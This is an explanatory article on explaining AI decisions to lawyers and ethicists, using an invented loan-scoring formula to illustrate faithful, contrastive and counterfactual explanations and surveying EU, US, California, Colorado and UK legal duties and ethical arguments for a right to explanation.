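# Explaining AI decisions to lawyers and ethicists, and AI systems that explain themselves

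## What it means to explain an AI decision

An explanation of an AI decision is an account, given to a person, of how or why an artificial intelligence system produced a particular output. Lenders use such systems to score loan applicants, employers to sort job applications, and hospitals to suggest treatments. People without technical training have to deal with the results. An applicant wants to know why the bank turned her down, a lawyer has to defend the refusal, and an ethics board has to decide whether the bank should use the system at all. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to help them. With the spread of language models, which produce text, the field has also begun to study the explanations that AI systems give of their own outputs. A user can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get a fluent reply that may or may not be true.

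There is no generally agreed definition of explainability. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) collected several definitions from financial regulation in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements. US agencies define it as how a system uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD focuses on the affected person, who should be able to understand the outcome from easy-to-understand information. *Managing explanations* uses "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how, while the US standards institute NIST uses the two words the other way round.

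### How a trained model reaches a decision

A trained model gets its rule from examples rather than from a programmer who writes it, as in a conventional program. Its designers collect past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers repaid or failed to repay, and choose a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure runs the cases through the model, compares each output with the known outcome and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until further adjustments bring little improvement. When a new application arrives, the model combines the applicant's data with the parameters to produce a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a yes or a no.

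Nobody wrote the resulting rule, which exists only as the parameter values and the arithmetic that connects them. In a simple model such as a linear regression, which has one number per input, a person can still read off how much each input counts. A deep neural network passes its inputs through several layers, in which thousands of parameters or more interact, and no single parameter stands for anything a loan officer would recognise. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Language models also commonly draw each next word at random from the likely candidates, so the same input can lead to different outputs, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out.

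A *black box* is a system that lets a person see its inputs and outputs but not follow the steps between them. A *readable model* is one whose own rules a person can follow from input to output. The technical literature calls such models "interpretable".

### The example of a loan refusal

An invented lender scores its applicants with this formula:

score = 60 − 10I − 15P − 4A − 5(I × P)

Each letter is 1 if a mark against the applicant applies and 0 if it does not. I stands for a low income, P for a missed payment, and A for less than two years at the current address. The last term takes off five further points when low income and a missed payment occur together. The lender approves at 50 points or more. Three marks allow eight kinds of applicant:

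| Marks against the applicant | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | Approval |
| Short time at address | 56 | Approval |
| Low income | 50 | Approval |
| Low income, short time at address | 46 | Refusal |
| Missed payment | 45 | Refusal |
| Missed payment, short time at address | 41 | Refusal |
| Low income, missed payment | 30 | Refusal |
| All three | 26 | Refusal |

The applicant in this example has all three marks against her. She scores 60 − 10 − 15 − 4 − 5 = 26, and the lender refuses her the loan.

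This formula is useful here because it is a model short enough to read. Anyone can check a proposed explanation of the refusal against it, which is seldom possible with a real system.

### Three reasons why a system may be a black box

The lender's system is still a black box to the applicant, who has never seen the formula. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three sources of this opacity. An organisation may keep its system secret to protect its business or to prevent people from gaming it. The reader may lack the training to follow code or mathematics. Or the system's size and the way its parts interact may make it too complex for even an expert with full access to follow.

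Disclosure by itself removes only secrecy. If the lender publishes its formula, an applicant who is comfortable with algebra can work out her own 26 points, but one who is not will need someone to explain the formula in words. Neither disclosure nor such an explanation removes complexity. Three yes-or-no inputs give eight kinds of applicant, so a small table can show everything the system does. Twenty such inputs give more than a million kinds, and a neural network has no list of points per input that could replace the table. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that even where a developer has made a language model's parameters public, outsiders still find it hard to assess how the model will behave.

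Secrecy can also keep the firm that makes a decision from fully understanding the AI it uses. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the respondents had only a partial understanding of their AI because it came from outside suppliers.

The recent case of SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, shows how far disclosure goes in practice. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, and banks, shops and telephone companies check its scores before they sign a contract. Its earlier method used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*, and critics had long called it opaque. In March 2026 the company introduced a new score that consumers can work out for themselves, as Fiedler (2026) reported at the launch in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*. Consumers add up their points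 for twelve criteria to get a score on a scale from 100 to 999. SCHUFA calls this the world's first completely transparent credit score.

The claim holds for the new score, which many companies do not yet use. SCHUFA says in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that around 25 percent of the companies that used its older industry scores now use the new one, and it expects around 50 percent of customers to do so by the end of 2026. If one of the other companies turns a person down, the points that person adds up may have played no part in the decision.

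The new score did not end the complaints either. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses case descriptions that advice centres wrote between March and May 2026. The centres chose especially striking cases, so the analysis cannot be used to estimate how common such complaints are, but it does show what people still ask once a scoring rule is public. They want several different kinds of answers, which the word "explanation" tends to lump together.

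### What kind of explanation

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, count at least five philosophical definitions of explanation. They adopt the one they find closest to legal usage, which defines an explanation as an answer to a question, spoken or implied, that helps its audience understand the matter. Under this definition, one has to identify the question being asked, which is useful because "explain this decision" can stand for several questions.

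A *general explanation* describes how a system decides cases overall. For the invented lender, it would be: "We refuse anyone who has missed a payment, and anyone who has both a low income and less than two years at their address." An *individual explanation* accounts for one decision: "You lost 10 points for income, 15 for a missed payment, 4 for your address and 5 for the combination of the first two." Technical authors call these global and local explanations. Organisations sometimes give a general explanation when a person has asked for an individual one. vzbv records that a consumer in Bavaria told his advice centre he had asked SCHUFA specific questions and received only a general explanation.

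An explanation is *faithful* if it names what drove the model's decision, and *plausible* if it sounds right to a reader. "The missed payment took more points off your score than any other single mark" is faithful to the lender's formula. "Your debts are too high for your income" is plausible, but the formula contains no term for debt. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two qualities and that the confusion is dangerous. They describe a judge who receives a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may leave the judge worse off than any other kind.

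According to Jacovi and Goldberg, people can judge only how plausible an explanation is, because anyone who could see whether it was faithful to the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each of its answers, but in fact highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon rely on the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

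Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it must leave something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg think we will probably never find a strictly faithful one. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use and kind of case. A faithful explanation can also reveal a model's faults. Sovrano and colleagues stress that if a model discriminates against a group, an explanation that correctly shows the discrimination is faithful.

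A *justification* gives reasons why a decision is right or lawful. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, distinguishes this from an account of how the decision was actually made. For example, a lender might justify refusing a loan by saying that people who have missed a payment are more likely to miss another, and that a careful lender takes this into account. That justification could be sound even if the lender had decided by tossing a coin.

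The reverse also happens. In one of the cases vzbv collected, a consumer in Hesse asked, "What has my flat to do with my finances?" The consumer evidently knew that housing counted towards the score and was asking for a justification, which more detail about the calculation would not have provided. The applicant in the example could ask the same about the four points she lost for her address.

### Why this and not that

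When people ask why an event happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had expected, not everything that led to it. Miller writes that a why-question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", even when the speaker leaves Q out, and he ranks this among the most important findings for designers of explainable AI. Philosophers call P the fact and Q the foil. A *contrastive explanation* is an answer that addresses both.

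Whether an answer is good depends on the foil, the alternative that the question contrasts with what happened. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of Elmo, who drank the water. "Because he was thirsty" is a good answer if the question was why he drank at all, but not if it was why he drank water rather than tea, since tea would also have quenched his thirst. "Because he hates tea" answers the second question but not the first.

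The explanation for the loan refusal also depends on the comparison, even though the refusal and the formula stay the same. If the applicant asks why the lender refused her but approved a colleague whose only mark is a low income, the answer is her missed payment and her short time at the address. Her low income doesn't explain the difference, because the colleague has a low income too. If she compares herself instead with a neighbour whose only mark is a short time at the address, the answer is her low income and her missed payment.

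Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish three such contrasts. A person may ask why a thing has one property rather than another, why it differs from another thing, or why it used to be one way and is now another. The last kind recurs in the German complaints. According to vzbv, one consumer objected that the old system had still raised their score and the new one sharply lowered it a day later. A published table of points can show how the new score is calculated but not why the score fell overnight, because explaining the fall requires comparing the old rules with the new ones, and the table contains only the new ones.

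Contrastive answers are usually easier to give than complete ones because the explainer can leave out every cause that the fact and the foil share. But people often don't state the foil, so the explainer has to ask what it is or guess. Reading "Why did you refuse me?" as "Why did you refuse me rather than not refuse me?" does not help, because the philosopher Peter Lipton showed, in Miller's account, that a full answer to that question has to list all the causes.

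Some philosophers doubt that every explanation is contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that curious people sometimes ask about plain facts without an alternative in mind. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports David-Hillel Ruben's objection that traditional theories can handle contrasts well enough without a special theory. Neither objection matters much here, because a person who asks about a refusal had generally hoped for an approval.

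People also pick one or two causes from a long list and treat those as the explanation, and Miller notes that certain biases influence the choice. They find statistics unsatisfying unless a cause comes with them, so "applicants like you default more often" will not satisfy many people. Selecting causes makes explanations usable, but it can also make true statements misleading. "We refused you because of the missed payment" names the factor that counted most against the applicant, and she will probably conclude that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. But she would then have scored 46, and the lender would still have refused her.

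### Four readers of one refusal

People in different professions mean different things by an explanation and need it for different purposes. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, describe computer scientists as wanting explanations that people can understand and act on, and lawyers as wanting to examine a system's inner workings so that they can prevent injuries or establish who was at fault. The ten physicians they interviewed about an imaginary prescribing system worried instead about typing errors in patient records, patients unlike those in the data, and colleagues who would defer to the machine under time pressure. An account of the model's arithmetic would have addressed few of these concerns. Yet Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that most existing requirements for financial firms do not distinguish between audiences.

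The applicant needs an individual explanation, in a few plain sentences, that addresses the contrast she has in mind. It should show her whether the lender has a fact wrong, such as recording a payment she made as missed, and whether it is worth applying again. The formula would not help her much unless someone explained it.

The lender's lawyer needs an explanation that will survive a challenge. It has to be faithful to the formula, because the other side may obtain the formula and compare the two. It also has to include what the law requires and justify each mark, since a court may ask why time at an address should count at all.

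An ethics board is less interested in this one applicant than in everyone the rule affects. It needs a general explanation, along with figures on who loses points and for what. Losing points for a short time at an address affects people who have recently left home or moved for work. In vzbv's collection, a 22-year-old in Saxony complained that the SCHUFA score counted the normal circumstances of his age as risk factors. The board has to decide whether any gain in accuracy is worth the effect on these people.

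To check whether the system works as intended, the engineer needs the complete rule, the data behind it and the exact score. The applicant is refused whether the score is 26 or 31, but an engineer who saw 31 would know that the program had left out the term for having both a low income and a missed payment.

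## What the law requires an explanation to contain

Before anyone writes to the applicant, the lender's lawyer has to work out whether the law covers the refusal, who owes whom an explanation, when it is due, and what it must contain. The answers depend on where the applicant lives. The European Union has two rights to an explanation, one in its data protection law and one in its AI Act. Since the 1970s, long before lenders used machine learning, US federal law has required them to give reasons for refusing credit. The United Kingdom started with the EU's data protection rules and has since loosened them.

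### Decisions that EU data protection law covers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, does not mention artificial intelligence. It places duties on *controllers*, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, and gives rights to the people the data describe. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The applicant's refusal therefore falls under Article 22 if nobody at the lender looked at her case, whether her 26 points came from a neural network or from a scoresheet an employee wrote by hand.

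Article 22 allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant have a human intervene, give her view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" causes most of the difficulty. If a credit bureau calculates a score and a bank uses it, for instance, each can say that the other made the decision. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 7 December 2023, a bank had refused someone a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score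 is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise people could not have got an explanation from either company, since the bureau would have had no duty to give one and the bank would not have known how the score was calculated.

A company may also have an employee review the system's output before the decision becomes final. The Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation in March 2025 on how much that employee has to do. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the authority wrote in its draft that human assessors need real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when a case calls for it. If a loan officer approved every refusal on her screen, the decision would still fall under Article 22.

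### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the same authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest GDPR penalty yet according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. More than 170 drivers in France had complained through a human rights association in 2020, and the case moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

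Uber's systems suspended drivers with low customer ratings and drivers they flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate a fare. The Dutch data protection authority found that the systems also permanently deactivated some drivers whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, explains that these counted as automated decisions because no human was involved and a driver with a blocked account could not earn money through the platform. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the authority also found Uber had breached Article 13 by telling drivers too little about the automated decisions. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the practices.

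Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. It has appealed, and on 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that there was no final court decision, so the courts may still reduce or annul the fine. The fine shows how seriously one regulator takes the absence of human review. But a lawyer can learn little from the case about what an individual explanation should contain, because it concerned decisions that Uber was not allowed to automate in this way and general information that drivers did not receive.

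### The dispute over a right to explanation

When Article 22 does cover a decision, the GDPR requires the controller to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. This wording appears in Articles 13 and 14, which require the controller to provide the information when it obtains people's data, from them or from someone else, and in Article 15, which lets people ask for it later.

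Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this gives people a right to an explanation of the specific decision made about them. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) that the GDPR would in effect create such a right. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017).

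Their case rested largely on where the wording appears in the regulation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, and recitals are introductory statements that help courts interpret a regulation but are not binding by themselves. Article 22, which is binding, lists human intervention, the chance to express a view and the chance to contest the decision, but not an explanation. Articles 13 and 14 require a controller to give information about the "logic involved" before it has decided anything, so that information can only describe the system in general. Article 15 uses identical wording, and Wachter and her co-authors concluded that it requires no more. On their reading, the applicant could find out that the lender looks at income, payment record and address, but not why she got 26 points.

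Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles took the other side later in 2017, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They interpret "meaningful" according to the information's purpose. If people have a right to contest a decision, information must help them contest it to be meaningful to them.

The dispute was therefore partly about how to interpret the text. Readers who focus on where the words appear find a right to a general explanation, while those who focus on the words' purpose also find a right to an individual one. The Court of Justice settled the dispute in 2025, relying heavily on purpose.

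### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to give or extend a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court documents call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough for the contract.

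CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this was too little for her to understand how the company had reached the score. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet sent her nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

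CK then asked the Administrative Court in Vienna to enforce the ruling. The court appointed an expert to determine exactly what the company should hand over. The expert's list included the data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check all this, Dun & Bradstreet would also have had to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

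The information the company gave CK showed that she had very good credit standing, but the assessment it gave the phone operator had led the operator to refuse her. The Vienna judges pointed out that if she could not verify what she was told, any controller could answer a request with incorrect information. They asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

### What the Court decided

The Court began by comparing the GDPR's language versions. Where the English has "meaningful", some use a word closer to "useful" or "relevant", and others stress how important the information is. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both intelligible and worth having. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the Court used both in its own formulation.

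The Court then reasoned that people need this information mainly to express their view of an automated decision and contest it. They cannot properly do either without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court concluded that Article 15 gives them a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced in their case. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, easy to understand and easy to access.

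A controller cannot satisfy the law by sending only a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The expert in Vienna had listed the formula as part of the minimum information, but the Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt that list. It referred instead to regulators' guidelines under which a controller should find simple ways to state its criteria and need not always disclose the full algorithm. The complexity of a system does not excuse the controller from explaining it. The person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), "how they have been used".

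The Court of Justice also named one kind of answer that could be enough for a credit profile. The Vienna judges could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Technical authors call such a statement of what would have had to be different a *counterfactual explanation*. For the applicant in the example, the lender might write:

> We used your income, your payment record and how long you have lived at your address. You needed 50 points and had 26. Without the missed payment you would have had 46, and we would still have refused you. We would have approved you if you had not missed the payment and had also had either a higher income or at least two years at your address.

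This letter contains no algebra, names the data and explains how they would have had to differ for a different result. But the Court only said that a judge *could* accept such an answer for profiling of this kind, so the letter may not be enough to comply. For example, a judge might want to see the points for each mark, which the letter does not give.

The word "actually" matters at least as much as the demand for plain language, because with it the Court requires an explanation to be faithful as well as understandable. A clear letter would still fail if the lender's staff wrote it from an old version of the formula. The Court applied this requirement to the "equal weighting" that Dun & Bradstreet had described. If the profiling behind the refusal gave a different result from the one the company reported to CK, the company has to explain the difference and how it reached the result behind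 the refusal.

The judgment gives the applicant less help in checking whether an explanation is faithful. The opening words of Article 15(1) entitle her to a copy of the data the lender holds about her, and she can correct a payment it wrongly recorded as missed. But the Court did not require controllers to give people everything they would need to recalculate their scores. If she suspects that the lender has described the wrong calculation, she will usually need a regulator or a court to examine the one it used.

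### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to answer further on grounds of trade secrecy. It had support from Austria's data protection act, which excluded access, as a rule, where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice found this provision incompatible with the GDPR, because the right of access and trade secrecy must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

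Under the judgment, a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the protected information to the competent regulator or court. The regulator or court then weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part. The same procedure applies if the information includes other people's personal data. The list of other scores that CK's expert wanted might have included such data.

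The GDPR's preamble says that respect for trade secrets should not result in withholding all information. The lender's lawyer may therefore argue that the exact points per mark are secret, but she may not advise the lender to send the applicant a letter that mentions only trade secrets. The Court left regulators to weigh a scoring formula's commercial value case by case, so lenders and applicants will find it hard to predict the outcome.

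### What the Dutch regulator expects

National regulators have to turn "procedure and principles" into guidance companies can follow. The Dutch data protection authority's April 2026 draft guidelines on automated decision-making (ADM) give more detail than the judgment, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). The authority accepted comments until 26 May. PPC Land still described the guidelines as a draft in late August, so companies should read them as the regulator's current view rather than settled law.

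Under the draft, a company must give a general explanation without being asked, usually before making a decision, for instance while a customer fills in the application form. This explanation covers every category of personal data that the system may use and how heavily the factors count overall. On request, the company must also give an individual explanation. It must state which of the person's data served as factors, how they counted in that person's case, what steps the algorithm took, including intermediate results such as scores or categories, and how the data relate to the decision.

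For the invented lender, the general explanation could be a paragraph on the application page saying that the lender scores income, payment record and time at address, and that a missed payment counts most. The individual explanation would start from 60 points and subtract 10 for the applicant's income, 15 for her missed payment, 4 for her time at the address and 5 more for having both a low income and a missed payment, leaving her score of 26. This is more information than the counterfactual letter contains. The authority accepts both weights and counterfactual answers as techniques for explaining complex models, but warns that a company may have to add more information.

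The authority reconciles a list of steps and intermediate scores with the Court's insistence on brevity by presenting the explanation in layers. The applicant first sees a short overview with the decision, its consequences, her rights and the data that mattered most. She and her lawyer can click through to the details if they want them.

The draft takes the same position on secrecy as the Court and extends it to companies that fear people will game the system. In both situations, the company has to identify a concrete interest that deserves protection, not just a general worry. It also has to tell the person that it is limiting the explanation and why, and still find some way to explain what the algorithm does. The authority also wants companies to plan for explanation when they design a system. A lender that considers how to explain a model only after buying it may be unable to explain it.

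### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions leave a large gap because they cover only decisions based solely on automated processing. They don't apply if a loan officer really considers an applicant's case and then refuses her partly because of the score. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers that refusal too, because it applies to decisions made "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, including decisions made by a person.

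Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system, to explain clearly and meaningfully what part the system played in a decision about her and what the decision's main elements were. The decision must have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers most of the uses of AI listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, education and credit scoring, but not safety components in critical infrastructure.

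CK claimed her explanation under the GDPR from the firm that calculated the score, but under Article 86 of the AI Act she would ask the phone operator that used it. If the lender does its own scoring, as in the example, the applicant would ask the lender under either law. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so a person who faces a fully automated refusal would normally rely on the GDPR.

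The Act covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, so some scoring rules fall outside it. If a training procedure produced the lender's point values, there is a good case that the Act applies. If an employee chose them by hand and put them in a spreadsheet, the lender can argue that it does not use an AI system, though the GDPR would still apply.

Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, although the EU has postponed the Act's main duties for Annex III systems from that date to 2 December 2027. The EU made this change in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's guide that Microsoft promoted, explains that technical standards were not ready and that member states were still setting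 up the authorities they needed. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 86 is unchanged and is not among the exceptions to the general starting date of 2 August 2026.

On paper, the right to an explanation has taken effect sixteen months before the duties that would make it easier to honour. These include the technical documentation and transparency that the developer of a high-risk system owes. A bank that bought its model may have to explain it before the AI Act obliges the seller to document it. The bank's lawyer should secure the necessary information by contract.

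It is debatable whether the right can already be enforced. First, Article 86 applies to "high-risk" systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in the part of the Act that the EU postponed. Second, under the transitional rule in Article 111, "this Regulation" applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A literal reading would exempt deployers of these older systems from Article 86 and the rest of the Act, except its outright prohibitions. Public authorities would have until August 2030 to comply.

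CMS describes the exemption more narrowly, as relief from the postponed duties in Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on that reading it would still apply. The literal reading follows the wording of Article 111, but it would leave the August 2026 date with almost no effect, since nearly every system in use today was on the market before December 2027. The narrow reading avoids that problem. Until a court decides between them, a lender would be unwise to rely on the literal reading to refuse an explanation, especially since the GDPR may require one anyway.

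### The United States: reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a creditor to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application, without being asked. If the creditor refuses credit, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The duty applies whether a person, a scoresheet or a neural network made the decision, so the decision need not be "solely" automated.

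Regulation B also bars a creditor from saying only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. For the applicant in the example, "Your score was 26 and we require 50" would be unlawful as the only reason given, even though it is accurate. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored, and the creditor may not omit a factor that was a principal reason. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

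The commentary allows more than one way of choosing the principal reasons from a scoring system, and it describes two. One is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. The other is to compare her with all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal, so here too the explanation depends on the comparison used.

American notices can be very short. The commentary says that a creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Its own example is length of residence, which the notice may list without adding that the period was too short. The lender could comply by listing her payment record, her income and her length of residence. She would learn which facts to check and could correct a mistake, but she would not learn that clearing up the missed payment alone would have left her at 46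 points, still four short. The lender would not have to justify counting her address either. The commentary requires it to disclose the real reason even if the applicant cannot see how that reason relates to her ability to repay.

If the lender used a credit score from a credit bureau, a second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose that score and the key factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the score but may not explain why the lender refused the application.

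The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. This removed the agency's advice on how to read the law, but the Act and the regulation still require lenders to give specific reasons. Neither exempts a lender that cannot extract accurate reasons from a complex model.

### State laws beyond credit

The federal duty covers people who apply for credit, but not people whom an algorithm turns down for a job. California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 that will fill part of this gap. Businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, including those about employment, housing, education, health care and lending, must comply from 1 January 2027.

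The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business must give notice before it uses the technology. If a consumer later asks, the business must explain its purpose in using the technology, the logic by which the technology processed her information to produce an output about her, and the outcome, including how the business used the output. This is close to the EU's individual explanation. However, the rules let a business withhold trade secrets without sending the dispute to a regulator, whereas the Court of Justice requires that step first. The rules also cover less of the credit industry than the list of decisions suggests, because the underlying California privacy act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

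Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, was meant to give people a statement of the principal reasons for an adverse decision and of how the AI system had contributed to it. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then took up the subject again in SB 26-189. An order limits enforcement of SB 26-189, so a lawyer in Colorado has to read the order alongside the statute before advising a company on its obligations.

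### The United Kingdom after the 2025 reform

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives companies more freedom to automate decisions than they have in the EU. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a note by the law firm Mills & Reeve, explains that companies may now rely on their *legitimate interests*, a broad legal basis that requires neither a contract nor the person's consent. A lender could in principle use this basis to score and refuse applicants automatically.

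A lender that uses this freedom must give people information about its automated decisions and a way to contest them, including human review. Because of these safeguards, Mills & Reeve warn that the reform does not mean Uber's treatment of its drivers would have been lawful in the UK. The reform mainly changes when a company may automate, and has much less effect on an applicant's position after a refusal.

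The UK also kept the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, in the same words that the Court of Justice interpreted in CK's case. British courts may take the Court's ruling on "procedure and principles actually applied" into account, but they do not have to follow it because it was given after the end of 2020.

### The duties side by side

| Duty | Who owes it | What the explanation must contain | Date and timing |
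|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The controller, to anyone whose data it uses for automated decisions | The existence of automated decision-making, meaningful information about its logic, its significance and expected consequences | Since May 2018; without a request, in connection with obtaining the data |
| EU: GDPR, Article 15 | The controller, to the person who asks; this can include a credit bureau | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form | Since May 2018, as the Court interpreted it in February 2025; normally within one month of a request |
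| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer of a high-risk system, to the affected person | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | From 2 August 2026, with doubts about its effect before 2 December 2027; on request |
| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The creditor, to the applicant | The specific principal reasons for the refusal | In force; notice within 30 days of a completed application |
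| California: rules on automated decision-making technology | A business that uses the technology for significant decisions, to the consumer | The purpose, the logic as applied to the consumer, the outcome and how the business used the output | From 1 January 2027; notice before use, and the explanation on request |
| UK: data protection law after the 2025 Act | The controller, to the affected person | Information about the automated decision, with a way to contest it and obtain human review; information about the logic on request | In force |

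## What ethical review asks of an explanation

An American lender can legally give length of residence as a reason for refusing a loan without saying why it should count. An employer in a place with no rules on automated hiring does not have to explain a rejection. An ethics board that reviews automated decision systems has to decide what their owners owe people beyond what the law requires. Philosophers defend a moral duty to explain on several grounds, and what a good explanation must include depends on the ground.

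### Planning ahead and contesting errors

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and used its results to help decide whom to fire. Teachers could find nobody to explain the results. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) discusses the case and bases the right on an interest she calls *informed self-advocacy*. People advocate for themselves in this sense when they tell decision-makers what matters to them, adapt their behaviour to the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes, and they cannot do this well if they have to guess the rules.

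A right restricts what others may do, so Vredenburgh requires more than an interest to justify one. The interest must be weighty, widespread and under threat. There must be no other way to protect it equally well, and the right must not impose burdens that anyone could reasonably reject. She thinks a right to explanations meets these conditions in institutions that hold power over people who cannot realistically avoid them. Lending is an example if people need credit to carry out their plans.

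To plan, the applicant in the example needs to know the rule and what she can do about it. Since the lender refuses everyone with a missed payment on record, it would help her most to know how long the missed payment will count. After that, she only needs to have lived at her address for two years. A list of her marks and their points contains everything in this plan except the date the missed payment stops counting, but few people would work out the plan from the list.

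Vredenburgh also wants people to learn what generally causes the outcome the rule is meant to predict, which here is repayment. Those causes can differ from what changes the score. An applicant could regain four points by keeping her name on the lease of a flat she has left, but this would not make her more likely to repay. If the lender knew that automatic payments help people keep up with a loan, it would improve her prospects and reduce its own risk by telling her so.

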